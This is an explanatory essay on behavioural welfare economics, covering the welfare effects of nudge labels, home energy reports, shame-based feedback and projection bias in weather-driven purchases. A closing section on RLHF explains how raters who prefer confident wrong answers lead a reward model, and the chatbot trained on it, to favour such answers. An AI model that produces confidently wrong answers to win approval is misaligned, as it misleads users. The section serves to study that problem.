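The car experiment took place in April 2021 with members of an online panel recruited to represent the American population. Participants imagined that their main car had broken down and that they would lease a replacement for three years. They first stated the most they would pay per year for each of four sedans if petrol were free. Three of the cars get 30 miles per gallon and the fourth, a Ford Fusion, gets 23. They then chose between the Fusion and the more efficient cars at various prices, assuming that petrol cost what they had paid in 2019.

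The researchers used the earlier answers to calculate what each person should have been willing to pay. Suppose someone would like two cars equally if petrol were free, but would spend $304 a year more on petrol with the Fusion. She should choose the Fusion only if its lease costs at least $304 a year less. If she accepts it for $169 less, her bias is the $135 difference. These figures match the averages in the study, where people acted as if they ignored 44 percent of the difference in fuel costs. Nobody leased a car, but participants earned between $1 and $10 depending on how well one of their choices matched their earlier answers.

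In autumn 2021, the researchers recruited 2,619 people for the drinks experiment through Facebook advertisements. Participants chose between 12-packs of their favourite sugary drinks and sugar-free drinks with similar flavours, and 22 percent of them received a pack they had chosen. Three days earlier, they had answered the nutrition test and self-control question from the 2019 soda study, which the researchers used to estimate each person's bias. The average bias was $2.56 per 12-pack, about twice what the soda study's estimate for American households implies. The advertisements aimed to attract soda drinkers, and these participants reported much less self-control than the national sample.

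In both experiments, everyone made a first set of choices without labels. For the second set, some people saw a randomly chosen label and a control group saw none. The car labels showed miles per gallon, average annual fuel cost, fuel cost based on the participant's own driving, or a government environmental badge called SmartWay. The drink labels were an enlarged nutrition panel, a stop sign with a health warning, and a warning with graphic pictures.

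People's valuations changed between the two rounds even in the control group, because people don't answer such questions consistently. But the changes varied more among people who saw a label. The researchers treat the extra variance as the variance of τ, assuming that people's inconsistency is unrelated to how the label affects them.

### What the labels did

The car results come from 1,267 people. To improve precision, the researchers excluded another 822 who gave extreme answers. The table combines all the labels in each experiment and gives figures in dollars per year for cars and dollars per 12-pack for drinks.

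| | Cars | Drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias plus external harm | 185 | 3.78 |
| Average effect on what people would pay | −59 | −0.43 |
| Standard deviation of the effect | 174 | 0.86 |
| Increase in the variance of distortions | 14,866 | 1.0 |
| Welfare effect with no tax | −0.07 | +0.11 |
| Welfare effect with no tax, if the labels affected everyone equally | +4.36 | +0.18 |
| Welfare effect with the best tax | −4.43 | −0.07 |

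The labels' average effects would lower the Fusion's market share by about 4 percentage points and that of sugary drinks by about 6. They offset roughly a third of the average distortion for cars and a ninth for drinks. But the effects varied widely. If they are normally distributed, as the researchers assume, the labels made more than a third of people value the Fusion more and nearly a third value sugary drinks more.

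The labels also didn't have their largest effects on the people with the largest biases. For cars, the correlation between the label's effect and estimated bias was about −0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For drinks, it was about 0.12, and the positive sign means that the labels reduced valuations less for people with larger biases. Each extra dollar of bias was associated with a reduction that was 8 cents smaller.

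In the car experiment, the gain from better average choices and the loss from greater variance are almost equal. The drink labels still produce a gain when there is no tax, because people overvalue sugary drinks so much that any general reduction in purchases helps. With the usual city tax of one cent an ounce, the formula gives a gain of about 3 cents per 12-pack. The labels lower welfare if the tax already corrects the whole average distortion. If a government sets a lower tax to protect poorer people, as in the soda study, a label's average effect may still help.

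Allcott and colleagues give standard errors for the quantities in the formula but not for the welfare effects. For cars, the covariance between bias and the label's effect is −7,744, with a standard error of 21,348. Changing it by one standard error would move the welfare effect by about $13 a year, so we can't tell from these data whether the car labels help or harm. The drink estimates are much more precise. Changing any one of the label estimates by one standard error moves the welfare effect by less than 2 cents.

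The car result also depends on who is in the sample. When the researchers exclude only the most extreme 1 percent of answers at each end, instead of 5 percent, their estimates imply that the labels reduce the variance of distortions. With the same slope of demand and the best tax, the labels would produce a gain of about $20 a year instead of a loss of $4. The sign also changes when the sample includes only people who were fairly close to indifferent between the cars, the group that matters in the theory. The equivalent check for drinks still shows a loss, of about 5 cents.

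### What makes a label well targeted

A label reduces the variance of distortions only if Cov(δ, τ) is below −½Var(τ). For the variance to fall, if the label lowers one person's valuation by a dollar more than another's, the first person's initial distortion must be, on average, more than 50 cents larger. A label that has larger effects on more biased people can therefore still do harm if its effects also vary enough for reasons unrelated to bias.

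The graphic warning had the largest average effect of the three drink labels, 51 cents, but it had less effect on the people who most needed it. Its effect on people who said they "definitely" drink sugary drinks more often than they should was little more than a third of its effect on everyone else. The nutrition panel had a smaller average effect, 45 cents, but its estimated gain with no tax was slightly larger (12 cents, against 10 for the graphic warning) because it raised the variance less.

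These figures leave out how people feel about the labels. In response to a hypothetical question, participants said they would pay, on average, about $2 to have the nutrition panel on a 12-pack of sugary drinks and about $1 to avoid the graphic warning. If those answers are even roughly right, these feelings outweigh the gains in the table.

Precise facts should produce less random variation than a warning, since a picture of rotting teeth doesn't show how much soda is too much. Among the car labels, the one with personalised fuel costs had the lowest variance, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference. Precise facts help less when people don't understand the units. The miles-per-gallon label had the highest variance and was the only car label with an estimated welfare loss.

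Variance is less of a concern if a label removes the same fraction of everyone's bias, because the variance then always falls, whether the label removes half of each mistake or a tenth. Allcott and colleagues point out that a 2023 study by John List and others relied on this assumption, which doesn't fit their own data.

*The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026), the later version of that study, compares nudges with taxes and subsidies using over 1,200 estimates from five markets. Its main calculations still assume that nudges reduce mistakes. Under that assumption, the best electricity tax produces about seven times the total gain of the best nudge, and price policies also do better for water, alcohol and flu vaccines. Nudges do better only for cigarettes. List and colleagues report that the ranking stays the same if nudges don't fully improve people's choices.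 But most of the studies they combine measure average effects, which can't show whether a particular nudge reaches the right people.

### How much depends on the measure of bias

Researchers can estimate the average and variance of a label's effect without knowing anyone's bias. They need individual biases only to find out how much of that variance is useful correction. The drink labels would reduce the variance of distortions only if the covariance between the label's effect and true bias were below −0.37, but the estimate is 0.13. If true biases vary as much as the estimated ones, that threshold corresponds to a correlation of about −0.35.

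A correlation that strong is possible if the survey misses the mistakes that labels correct. Suppose a woman scores well on the nutrition test and reports good self-control, but wrongly thinks that ginger ale contains little sugar. After seeing the nutrition panel, she is less likely to choose ginger ale. The researchers record a large effect on someone with little measured bias and count it as poor targeting, even though the label corrected a mistake. Allcott and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen systematically, and describe this as perhaps their strongest assumption. The assumption is more plausible for the graphic warning, which gives no facts about particular drinks, than for the nutrition panel.

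The car experiment doesn't need a survey of knowledge, but it relies on people knowing what they would pay for a car if petrol were free, and many probably didn't. The standard deviation of estimated bias is $735 a year, although someone who ignored petrol costs completely would have an average bias of only $304. Much of the measured variation must come from something other than inattention to fuel costs, such as careless or inconsistent answers. The method allows for such random errors, but they make it hard to tell whether the labels helped the right people.

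Neither experiment took place in a shop, and Allcott and colleagues don't expect their exact figures to apply elsewhere. They suggest testing a label in supermarkets by comparing each customer's purchases before and after the label appears, and surveying the same customers to estimate their biases.

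## Willingness to pay for nudges and information

The soda drinkers in the last section said they would pay to avoid a graphic warning. Studies that look only at what people buy miss this loss of welfare. Researchers can instead let people pay to receive or avoid a nudge, and treat the amount they will pay as its effect on their welfare. If people know what the nudge does for them, that amount reflects the money they save, the trouble they go to and how the nudge makes them feel, and researchers don't have to work out which choices were mistakes.

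Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, measured households' willingness to pay for home energy reports, which are letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. By mid-2015 the company Opower was sending them to 15 million households in nine countries. Utilities still use them, and *Home Energy Reports Deliver Real Savings* (2026), a review by the American energy-efficiency group ACEEE, gives average electricity savings of 0.31 to 2.29 percent in recent evaluations. These savings show that households respond to the letters, but not whether they are glad to get them.

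### What a change in behaviour leaves out

Suppose a household uses 100 units of gas at $1 each. A letter then leads it to use 90, the same reduction that a price rise of 10 cents would have caused. The household saves $10 whatever its reason for cutting back, but its welfare may rise or fall.

| What the letter does | Money saved | Comfort given up | Feelings | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
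| Corrects a 10-cent overvaluation of each extra unit | $10 | −$9.50 | 0 | +$0.50 |
| Causes 10 cents of guilt for each unit used | $10 | −$10.50 | −$9 | −$9.50 |
| Causes 10 cents of pride for each unit below 120 | $10 | −$10.50 | +$3 | +$2.50 |

In the first row, the household was using too much gas by mistake, and the units it gives up were worth slightly less than they cost. In the other two rows it was making no mistake, so it gives up comfort worth more than the money it saves. The guilty household also feels bad about the 90 units it still uses.

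Guilt changes behaviour like a tax, but it raises no revenue for a government to give back. Edward Glaeser argued in 2006 that many nudges are emotional taxes of this kind. A calorie count on a menu could act as such a tax on a diner who orders the cheesecake anyway and enjoys it less. Allcott and Kessler point out that a nudge can therefore be cheap and change behaviour a lot without making anyone better off.

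### Asking households to buy the reports

Allcott and Kessler worked with Opower and Central Hudson, a gas and electricity company in New York State. Opower randomly chose half of 19,929 gas customers to receive up to four reports in the winter of 2014–15. The researchers then asked the recipients, by post and by phone, to choose between cheques for various amounts and four more reports the next winter.

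Someone who prefers the reports plus a $9 cheque to a $10 cheque values the reports at $1 or more. If she also prefers a $10 cheque to the reports plus $5, she values them at no more than $5. Other questions let people show that they disliked the reports, for example by choosing $9 alone over the reports plus $10, which means giving up $1 to avoid them.

The researchers drew one of each respondent's choices at random and carried it out. This makes the survey incentive-compatible, meaning that people do best by answering honestly. But Central Hudson had to keep sending most of the reports to meet state energy-saving rules, so six of the seven questions each had only a 0.2 percent chance of being drawn. The survey mentioned a lottery but not these odds, so the real incentive to answer carefully was much weaker than it appeared.

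The answers still look meaningful. People who found the reports useful valued them more, and all six respondents who had already cancelled their reports gave negative valuations.

On average, households would pay $2.81 for the second winter's reports. About 20 percent would pay at least $9, while 34 percent valued the reports at zero or less. Most of that 34 percent were close to indifferent, but 6 percent of respondents would give up $9 or more to avoid the reports.

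Expected savings explain only part of these differences. Of the people surveyed by phone, 39 percent expected more reports to save them no gas, yet their valuations varied as much as other people's. Most respondents said the reports made them feel neither proud nor guilty, but heavy gas users were more likely to feel guilty or pressured. Valuations were 69 cents lower among people who were reminded that the reports compare them with their neighbours, though this difference could be due to chance.

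### Households that didn't answer

Only 24.5 percent of households answered either survey. The researchers gave more weight to respondents who resembled the households that didn't answer in characteristics such as income, age and gas use, which lowered the average valuation from $2.97 to $2.81. This adjustment can't correct for differences that aren't in the records.

The first postal survey came in the same envelope as the last report, so people who threw the reports away unopened never saw it. Predictably, those who returned it valued the reports more, at $4.36 on average, compared with $2.58 for people who answered only a later, separate mailing and $2.79 for people reached by phone. When the researchers treated the first group as representing only themselves, the overall average was $2.68.

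The phone survey gives some reason to think that the remaining households are similar. Interviewers called each number up to eight times, and people who answered on a late attempt valued the reports about as much as people who answered on the first. But if everyone who didn't respond valued the reports at zero, the average would be only 60 cents and the programme would lower welfare. Allcott and Kessler consider that assumption unrealistically pessimistic.

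They also had to assume average valuations for people whose valuations fell beyond the ends of the price list. They used $14.45 for people who would pay more than $9, and −$12.31 for those at the other end. Using $12 and −$12 instead lowers the overall average valuation by 47 cents.

### How far the usual evaluation overstates the gain

Regulators usually compare the value of the energy a programme saves with the cost of running it, ignoring any effort or discomfort for households. In the second winter, the reports reduced gas use by about 1.1 percent and saved the average household an estimated $4.91, but households would pay only $2.81 for the reports. The $2.10 difference is the estimated net cost to households of saving the energy. It includes time, guilt, colder rooms and money spent on insulation, minus the value of any pride they felt.

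The table shows how this changes the result, in dollars per household. The pollution figure is the amount of gas saved multiplied by the study's estimate of the harm per unit of gas.

| | Counting bill savings | Counting willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the household | 4.91 | 2.81 |
| Less pollution | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Revenue lost by the gas company | −2.53 | −2.53 |
| Cost of the reports | −2.22 | −2.22 |
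| Total | 2.87 | 0.77 |

The gas company charges more for gas than it pays, and uses the difference to cover fixed costs such as maintenance. When a household uses less gas, the company loses some of that revenue, and other customers eventually pay more. This loss almost cancels the benefit of less pollution, so the programme is worthwhile only if households value the reports enough.

The usual method overstates the gain by a factor of 3.7 (2.87/0.77), the same figure as in the latest working-paper abstract. The published article's abstract gives no multiple, but *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, the research network J-PAL's summary of the published study, gives the same gain of 77 cents and an overstatement of "almost four times."

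Earlier versions reported larger overstatements. The October 2015 version, written before the second winter's gas bills existed, estimated a gain of 70 cents and an overstatement by a factor of five. The October 2016 version estimated a gain of 49 cents and a factor of six. It calculated bill savings by multiplying the gas saved by an average price. But Central Hudson charges less per unit as a household uses more, so a later version estimated the effect on bills directly. This reduced the bill savings from $5.23 to $4.91 and the lost revenue from $2.80 to $2.53. The hidden cost to households fell by only 32 cents, from $2.42 to $2.10, but this was enough to lower the factor from six to 3.7 because the factor is calculated by dividing by a gain of less than a dollar.

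The multiple is also imprecise. The standard error of the bill savings is about $2.43, so the data can't rule out that households saved only $2.81 and had no hidden costs. The 77-cent gain depends much less on how much gas people saved, because the lost revenue and the benefit of less pollution rise and fall together. It depends mainly on the valuations, and therefore on what the researchers assume about people who didn't answer.

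In the published abstract, Allcott and Kessler add that the gains from home energy reports might be overstated by $620 million in total. They got this figure by assuming that hidden costs offset 43 percent of bill savings everywhere, as in the New York estimate, and applying that share to all the electricity that Opower said its reports had saved by January 2017. They call the calculation speculative. It applies an imprecise ratio from one gas company's second winter to complete electricity programmes around the world.

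The valuations are also useful for deciding who should get the reports. In the 2016 version, sending them to one more household costs society $2.16, and about 60 percent of households would not pay that much. Charging for the reports would exclude these households, but also people who would like the reports and never get round to ordering them. When a company in Ohio offered free reports to 250,000 customers, only 1.5 percent signed up. Allcott and Kessler instead used household records to predict who would benefit most, and estimated that sending the reports to those households would double the welfare gain.

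### The price of pride and shame

Some nudges work mainly through the pride or shame people feel when others can see their behaviour. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2022) puts a money value on these feelings, using experiments on exercise and charity. One took place at a YMCA gym. According to the AEA RCT Registry, a register of economics experiments, each day a participant visited earned a $2 donation, up to $60 in a month. Some participants would also receive an email listing everyone in their group, how often each had come and how much each had raised. The researchers asked people what they would pay to be included in this email, or to be left out of it.

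Public recognition encouraged the desired behaviour in all the experiments, but its emotional effects were very unequal. People who did well gained from it, and people who did badly lost. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the results of another of the experiments, in which students in a classroom, people in a laboratory and people online did a task that required effort.

An average valuation can hide this inequality. Suppose pride adds 50 cents of value for each visit above the group's average, and shame subtracts 50 cents for each visit below it. If the average is eight visits, a member who comes 12 times gains $2 and one who comes four times loses $2. The average value of the email is then zero, however much exercise it encourages. If shame grows faster than pride, the average is negative.

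Willingness to pay also depends on when people are asked. Someone asked at the start of the month may expect to make 12 visits but make only four, so she would pay for an email that will embarrass her. Asking her to value the email separately for each possible number of visits avoids this problem, provided that she can predict how she will feel.

Researchers can also observe whether people avoid a nudge. Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier (2012) studied whether people avoided door-to-door fundraisers and, according to Allcott and Kessler, concluded that these drives can lower welfare even while they raise money, because some people give only under social pressure. Avoidance shows that people dislike being asked, but converting it into dollars requires further assumptions that a price list doesn't need.

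### When a valuation repeats the mistake

Willingness to pay measures welfare only if people know what the nudge will do for them. This is a serious problem for information, which people have to value before they know what it says. The aspirin shopper in the first section loses $3.30 whenever she buys Bayer, because she wrongly thinks it is stronger than the store brand. A leaflet that corrected her would be worth $3.30 on her next purchase alone. But if she is certain that Bayer is stronger, she expects to learn nothing useful and won't pay for the leaflet. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the pills are equally strong, she will pay up to 33 cents. The more confident she is in her mistake, the less she will pay to have it corrected. Once she has read the leaflet, she knows what it was worth but has no reason to buy it again.

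Home energy reports partly avoid this circularity because each one contains new tips and figures. About half the households in the New York programme saw their ranking against their neighbours change during the year. After four reports, a household knows what kind of information the next four will contain and how it feels to read them, but still has something to learn. This is why Allcott and Kessler asked only about the second year. Their method can't measure the value of the first year, which may have been higher or lower, because no household had experience of the reports beforehand.

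Even after receiving the reports, a household can't easily tell how much it has saved because of them, since gas bills also vary with the weather and with prices. When Allcott and Kessler asked people how much the reports would save them, both the average and the median answer were too high. People who expected to save a dollar more valued the reports about 11 cents more. If higher expectations cause higher valuations at that rate, overestimating the savings by an average of $7 would inflate the average valuation by 77 cents, as much as the whole estimated welfare gain. Allcott and Kessler are cautious about these savings estimates, which varied widely and which nobody was paid to get right.

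Poor self-control causes a different problem. Suppose a diner would pay $2 for a menu without calorie counts. If she would order the cheesecake either way, the count only makes it less enjoyable, and $2 correctly measures the harm. But if the count would lead her to order fruit instead, and she would be glad of it the next day, her $2 may reflect the craving that the count would help her resist. A researcher who sees only the $2 can't tell which case it is.

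Asking a consumer in advance what she would pay for a reminder or a binding commitment helps only if she foresees the craving. She can then value either one correctly, but if she expects to resist, she will see no need for them. Experience may teach her how often she gives in. Even then, a researcher who uses her advance valuation is giving her plans priority over her cravings, which the first section showed is open to dispute.

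People may also refuse information because they would rather not know. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey found in 2013 that people at high risk of Huntington's disease often don't get tested, although those who know whether they have it make very different decisions about their lives. One explanation is that they enjoy being hopeful and accept worse decisions to stay hopeful. If so, their refusal may correctly reflect the test's effect on their welfare, even though it protects a false belief. A researcher who wants to count only informed preferences would have to ignore the value of that hope. In the energy study, some people learned from their first report that they used more gas than they had thought. They valued further reports about as much as everyone else, so this problem seems to have been small there.

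## Weather, purchases and returns as evidence of projection bias

A gym member who says in advance what an email about her attendance is worth to her has to predict how she will feel when it arrives. People tend to get such predictions wrong in a particular way: they expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, call this projection bias and describe it with a simple formula:

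predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in today's state.

A "state" is anything that changes how much someone enjoys a thing, such as hunger or the weather. A consumer with α = 0 predicts her future tastes correctly, while one with α = 1 thinks they will be the same as today's. If α is between 0 and 1, she knows which way her tastes will change but underestimates how much.

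Loewenstein and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week. Among people who were hungry when they chose and expected to be hungry when they ate, 78 percent picked something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, compared with 26 percent of people who were full and expected to be full. The other two groups fell in between, at 42 percent for people who were hungry but expected to be full and 56 percent for people who were full but expected to be hungry. If these percentages are treated as utilities, which is only a rough guide, α is about 0.3 and 0.4 respectively for these last two groups.

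### Ordering a coat on a cold day

Researchers can look up the weather, whereas they can't see how hungry a shopper is. Suppose a winter coat would be worth $100 to a woman if every day were cold and $40 if every day were mild. A third of days are cold and the rest are mild, so the coat is worth $60 to her over its life. It costs $70, so she shouldn't buy it.

If her α is 0.4, on a cold day she expects the coat to be worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 100, or $76, and orders it. When it arrives, she can return it for a refund, but this costs her $5 in postage and trouble, so she keeps it if she thinks it is worth at least $65. If it arrives on a cold day, she still thinks it is worth $76 and keeps it, but on a mild day she thinks it is worth only 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40, or $52, and sends it back.

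Without projection bias, the weather on the day someone orders a coat shouldn't affect her decision. The coat arrives later, so even a very impatient buyer gets no warmth from it that day. She also learns little from one cold day about the winters in which she will wear it. The season can matter to an unbiased buyer, because she will use a coat sooner if she buys it in November than in April. Researchers therefore have to separate the effect of an unusually cold day from that of normal weather for the time of year.

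This provides the outside reason that Bernheim and Taubinsky said researchers would need before calling a choice that varies with the weather a mistake, but it doesn't identify which day's choice is wrong. In the example, the valuation is $16 too high on cold days and $8 too low on mild days. Mild days are twice as common, so the errors average zero.

Projection bias leads people to buy too many durable goods on average. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that someone with a single chance to buy is as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. But most shoppers can come back another day, and buying is usually easier than undoing a purchase. A shopper who turns down a winter coat on ten mild days may still buy it on the first cold one.

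### What returns add

A cold day might lead people to order coats for a good reason, such as being reminded that their old one has a hole in it. Returns help to distinguish such reminders from mistakes. Suppose the coat is worth $20 more to a second woman than to the first in any weather. She expects it to be worth $96 on a cold day and $72 on a mild one, so she orders it in either and never returns it. On mild days only she orders, so there are no returns. On cold days both women order, and the first returns her coat if it arrives on a mild day. Orders placed on colder days are therefore more likely to be returned, which would not happen if the cold only reminded people of a real need.

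Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, tested this prediction with catalogue orders of cold-weather items. They estimated that if the temperature on the day of the order is 30°F lower, the probability of a return rises by 3.95 percent in relative terms. Busse, Pope and colleagues (2012), in *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, give the same result as 0.57 percentage points, which implies a baseline return rate of about 14.4 percent. The increase amounts to about six more returns per 1,000 orders.

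The figure of six in 1,000 excludes some people who ordered by mistake. The first woman keeps the coat if it arrives on a cold day, although it is worth $10 less to her than she paid. Others may keep a coat they regret because returning it is too much trouble or because they have grown attached to it. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who received a coffee mug wanted more money to part with it than they had predicted when they imagined owning it.

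Some returns are themselves mistakes. Suppose the coat is worth $72 to a third woman, and the weather changes her valuation by the same amounts as before. She is right to buy it for $70. But if it arrives on a mild day, she thinks it is worth $64 and returns it, which leaves her $7 worse off than if she had kept it. A return shows that someone changed her mind, but the weather can influence the decision to return a coat as much as the decision to buy it.

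A cold spell could also raise returns without any bias. Someone who needs a coat at once may order one, get tired of waiting, buy another in a shop and send the first one back. This explanation is harder to believe when people order gloves or hats they don't urgently need, but we can't distinguish it from projection bias using the return rate alone.

Conlin and colleagues also estimated a structural model, a full mathematical description of how people make their decisions, to measure the size of the bias. The 3.95 percent figure isn't enough for this. Suppose the coat were worth $140 in constant cold and $20 in constant mild weather, and the first woman's α were 0.2 instead of 0.4. Its true value would still be $60, and she would still expect $76 on a cold day and $52 on a mild one, so she would order and return exactly as before. To estimate α, a researcher therefore needs to know how much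 people's real enjoyment of a coat depends on the weather, which must come from the structure of the model or from other evidence.

### Convertibles in November

People might take more care when buying a car than when buying a coat. Busse and colleagues studied more than 40 million sales of new and used vehicles from about a fifth of new-car dealerships in the United States between 2001 and 2008. They compared each area's sales with its normal sales for the time of year.

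| Change in weather | Type of vehicle | Usual share of sales | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°F warmer than normal | Convertibles | 2.6% | +0.22 points (8.5%) |
| Snowstorm of about 10 inches | Four-wheel drives | 33.5% | +2 points (6%) |
| 20°F warmer than normal | Black vehicles | 12.6% | −0.26 points (2.1%) |
| Clear sky instead of overcast | Black vehicles | 12.6% | −0.71 points (5.6%) |

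An unusually warm week raised convertible sales in November as well as in spring, although a November buyer will probably have to wait months to enjoy the car. Extra warmth made no difference once the daily high was above about 80°F, perhaps because more heat doesn't make driving with the roof down any nicer.

Weather may affect only the timing of purchases. If a warm Saturday persuades someone to buy the convertible he was going to buy the following week, he has made no mistake, and sales should fall below normal soon afterwards. Busse and colleagues found that such shifts could not explain the rise in convertible sales or most of the rise in four-wheel-drive sales, though snow evidently did lead some people to buy a four-wheel drive a little earlier.

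Warm weather may also affect sales by making it easier for buyers to find out whether they like driving with the roof down. But clouds don't prevent a test drive, and cloud cover had a large effect on sales. The weather also influenced people who had owned a convertible before and so had less to learn.

The possibility that fine weather brings different people to the dealership is harder to rule out. Busse and colleagues measured each vehicle type's share of sales, so a general increase in customers on sunny days would not affect their results, but an increase in customers who like convertibles would. Their best evidence against this explanation is that people who bought in unusual weather were more likely to trade the vehicle in quickly. Like the catalogue returns, this suggests regret, whereas customers who already liked convertibles should have been happy with what they bought.

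### Swimming pools in August

Home buyers usually sign a contract about two months before the sale closes. Someone who signs in August, when a pool looks most attractive, will probably move in around October, when it is least useful. If buyers predicted their tastes correctly, a pool would add less to the price in August than in spring.

Busse and colleagues studied more than four million house sales and compared prices for the same house when it sold at different times of year. A house with a pool sold for 0.4 percentage points more, or about $1,600, if it went under contract in summer rather than winter, after allowing for the usual seasonal pattern in house prices. Central air conditioning also added more to the price in summer.

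The evidence is weaker for houses than for cars. If projection bias affects house prices, the value of fireplaces and large gardens should also change with the season, but it did not. Following the same house over time removes differences between houses, but people who look for a house in August may care more about swimming than those who look in January. Housing contracts also depend on the season rather than on unusual weather, so the researchers could not study the effect of something like a warm week in November, as they could for cars. The version of the study published in 2015 covers only cars.

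### Air conditioners and salience

The weather could affect purchases by directing people's attention rather than by distorting their predictions. On a hot day, a shopper may think mainly about how well an air conditioner cools a room and forget what it costs to run. Economists call a feature salient if it attracts attention by being surprising, prominent or different from its surroundings. In *Daily temperature and sales of energy-using durables*, Bonan, Cattaneo and colleagues (2024) argue that salience explains how Italians shop for air conditioners and tumble dryers.

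The data cover 112,428 visitors to the website of a large Italian retailer from June to mid-October 2018, matched to the local weather where each visitor was. Among people who looked at air conditioners and visited on more than one day, each extra 1°C raised the chance of buying one that day by 0.23 percentage points, or 6 percent. For dryers, each extra 1°C lowered the chance by 0.16 points, or 3 percent, and wind lowered it too. This makes sense because clothes dry faster outdoors when it is hot and windy.

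These comparisons are between hotter and cooler days for the same person, so they don't depend on who visits the site. On hotter days, people bought fewer dryers, and the temperature had no effect on purchases of fridges or dishwashers. If people had simply shopped online more because it was too hot to go out, they would have bought more of all three. Discounts don't seem to be the reason either. For the 22 air conditioners whose 2018 prices the researchers could find, prices were about €4 higher for each extra degree.

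Bonan and colleagues also checked whether people were buying because they needed cooling urgently. Most air conditioners have to be delivered and installed, which can take weeks, while a portable one works as soon as it arrives. Temperature had about the same effect on sales of both types. They found no sign that hot days merely brought purchases forward by up to 15 days, but someone who buys in July instead of the following June would look like an extra buyer in data that cover a single summer.

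The evidence against learning is less convincing. A heatwave may teach people who have never owned an air conditioner how much they need one. Bonan and colleagues reject this explanation because temperature affected sales even in the regions where ownership was highest. But the effect was smaller in regions where ownership was higher, as we would expect if some buyers were learning.

For each extra degree, air conditioner buyers decided about 0.3 days sooner, against an average of 3.4 days, and looked at fewer models. They also became more likely to view and buy models in the lowest efficiency group. Salience can explain both the faster search and the less efficient choices if heat makes buyers pay more attention to cooling power and less to running costs. Projection bias in its simplest form makes every air conditioner seem more useful and does not directly involve attention. But it could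 also shorten the search, because a buyer convinced that she will use the air conditioner all summer may see less reason to keep looking.

The efficiency result helps to separate two kinds of projection bias. A shopper may expect too many hot days, or she may predict the weather correctly but overestimate how much she will value cool air on a milder day. A shopper who expects too many hot days should also expect higher electricity bills and look for an efficient model. Shoppers did the opposite, so Bonan and colleagues think the second kind fits better. Busse and colleagues could not test this explanation for cars, but they also favoured it, because people know what weather to expect from forecasts and their own experience.

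Bonan and colleagues cite a conflicting earlier result from He et al. (2022), who found that American shoppers were more likely to buy an efficient air conditioner on hot days. Three quarters of the air conditioners bought in that study were efficient models, and people bought them in shops. These differences might explain the conflict, but nobody has shown that they do.

Bonan and colleagues follow a 2022 theory by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, in which projection bias is one effect of a salient feature of the present capturing people's attention. On this view, salience and projection bias aren't competing explanations for the sales, so there is no point in asking which is right. However, the answer makes a large difference when measuring welfare.

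### From a weather effect to a welfare loss

Under projection bias, a buyer's money-metric bias, γ, is α times the difference between the coat's value if every day were like today and its average value. In the example, γ is 0.4 × (100 − 60) = $16 on a cold day and −$8 on a mild one.

The loss depends on how many people this affects. Suppose there is one shopper for each dollar of true value, nobody can return anything, and the weather changes each shopper's valuation by as much as it changes the first woman's. On a cold day, the 16 shoppers who value the coat at between $54 and $70 buy it by mistake and lose $8 each on average, or $128 in total. On a mild day, the eight who value it at between $70 and $78 mistakenly turn it down and forgo $4 each on average, or $32 in total. If everyone has one chance to buy, on a random day, the expected loss is $64. If everyone can keep coming back until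 a cold day, the eight eventually buy the coat, but so do the 16, and the loss is $128.

This calculation requires only the product of α and the change in value, not α itself. A researcher could estimate that product from an equivalent price change, as in the supermarket tax experiment. If a cold day raised orders by as much as a $24 price cut would, the gap between the cold-day and mild-day biases would be $24. The projection bias formula then gives a bias of +$16 on cold days and −$8 on mild days, because it implies that errors average zero over all the days on which people might wear the coat.

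If salience is responsible, there is no such rule. People may judge coats correctly on mild days and overvalue them by $24 on cold ones, in which case the cold-day loss is $288 instead of $128. Or they may forget how unpleasant the cold is until they feel it, in which case they judge correctly on cold days and lose nothing. Bonan and colleagues say they don't assume people choose without bias in any particular weather, and they don't claim to measure the size of the bias. An Italian who buys an air conditioner in a heatwave may be correcting her earlier mistake of not buying one during the mild spring.

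Few researchers calculate a loss, partly for this reason and partly because they lack the data. Bonan and colleagues had no record of returns, and the retailer didn't give them prices. Even when there is a dollar figure, it may be mostly a transfer, as with branded painkillers. If summer buyers overpay by $1,600 for a house with a pool, the sellers receive that money.

In an earlier version of their paper, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) suggested mandatory cooling-off periods, during which buyers can cancel a purchase. A government could introduce such periods without knowing α or which day's choice is right. If cancelling cost nothing, the woman with the $60 coat would lose nothing when it arrived on a mild day. But she would still keep the coat if the cold weather lasted until the period ended, so the period would have to be long enough for the weather to change.

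## Expert and better-informed raters in AI preference learning

Developers of AI chatbots, like economists, try to infer people's preferences from their choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers from an AI model, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of answer the raters prefer. If raters mistakenly prefer answers with a certain fault, the model will produce more answers with that fault.

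### How a rater's mistake enters the reward

After collecting the comparisons, the developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If a and b are the scores of answers A and B,

probability that a rater prefers A = 1/(1 + e^(b − a)).

So if a share S of raters choose A over B, A's score is higher than B's by ln(S/(1 − S)). The painkiller study used the same logistic formula to analyse market shares.

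Suppose 73 percent of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. The reward model then scores the wrong answer 1 point higher. If only 27 percent would have preferred the wrong answer had they known the facts, it should score 1 point lower. In the terms of earlier sections, the reward model estimates decision utility, and the 2-point error is the counterpart of γ, measured in reward instead of dollars. Hiring more raters of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

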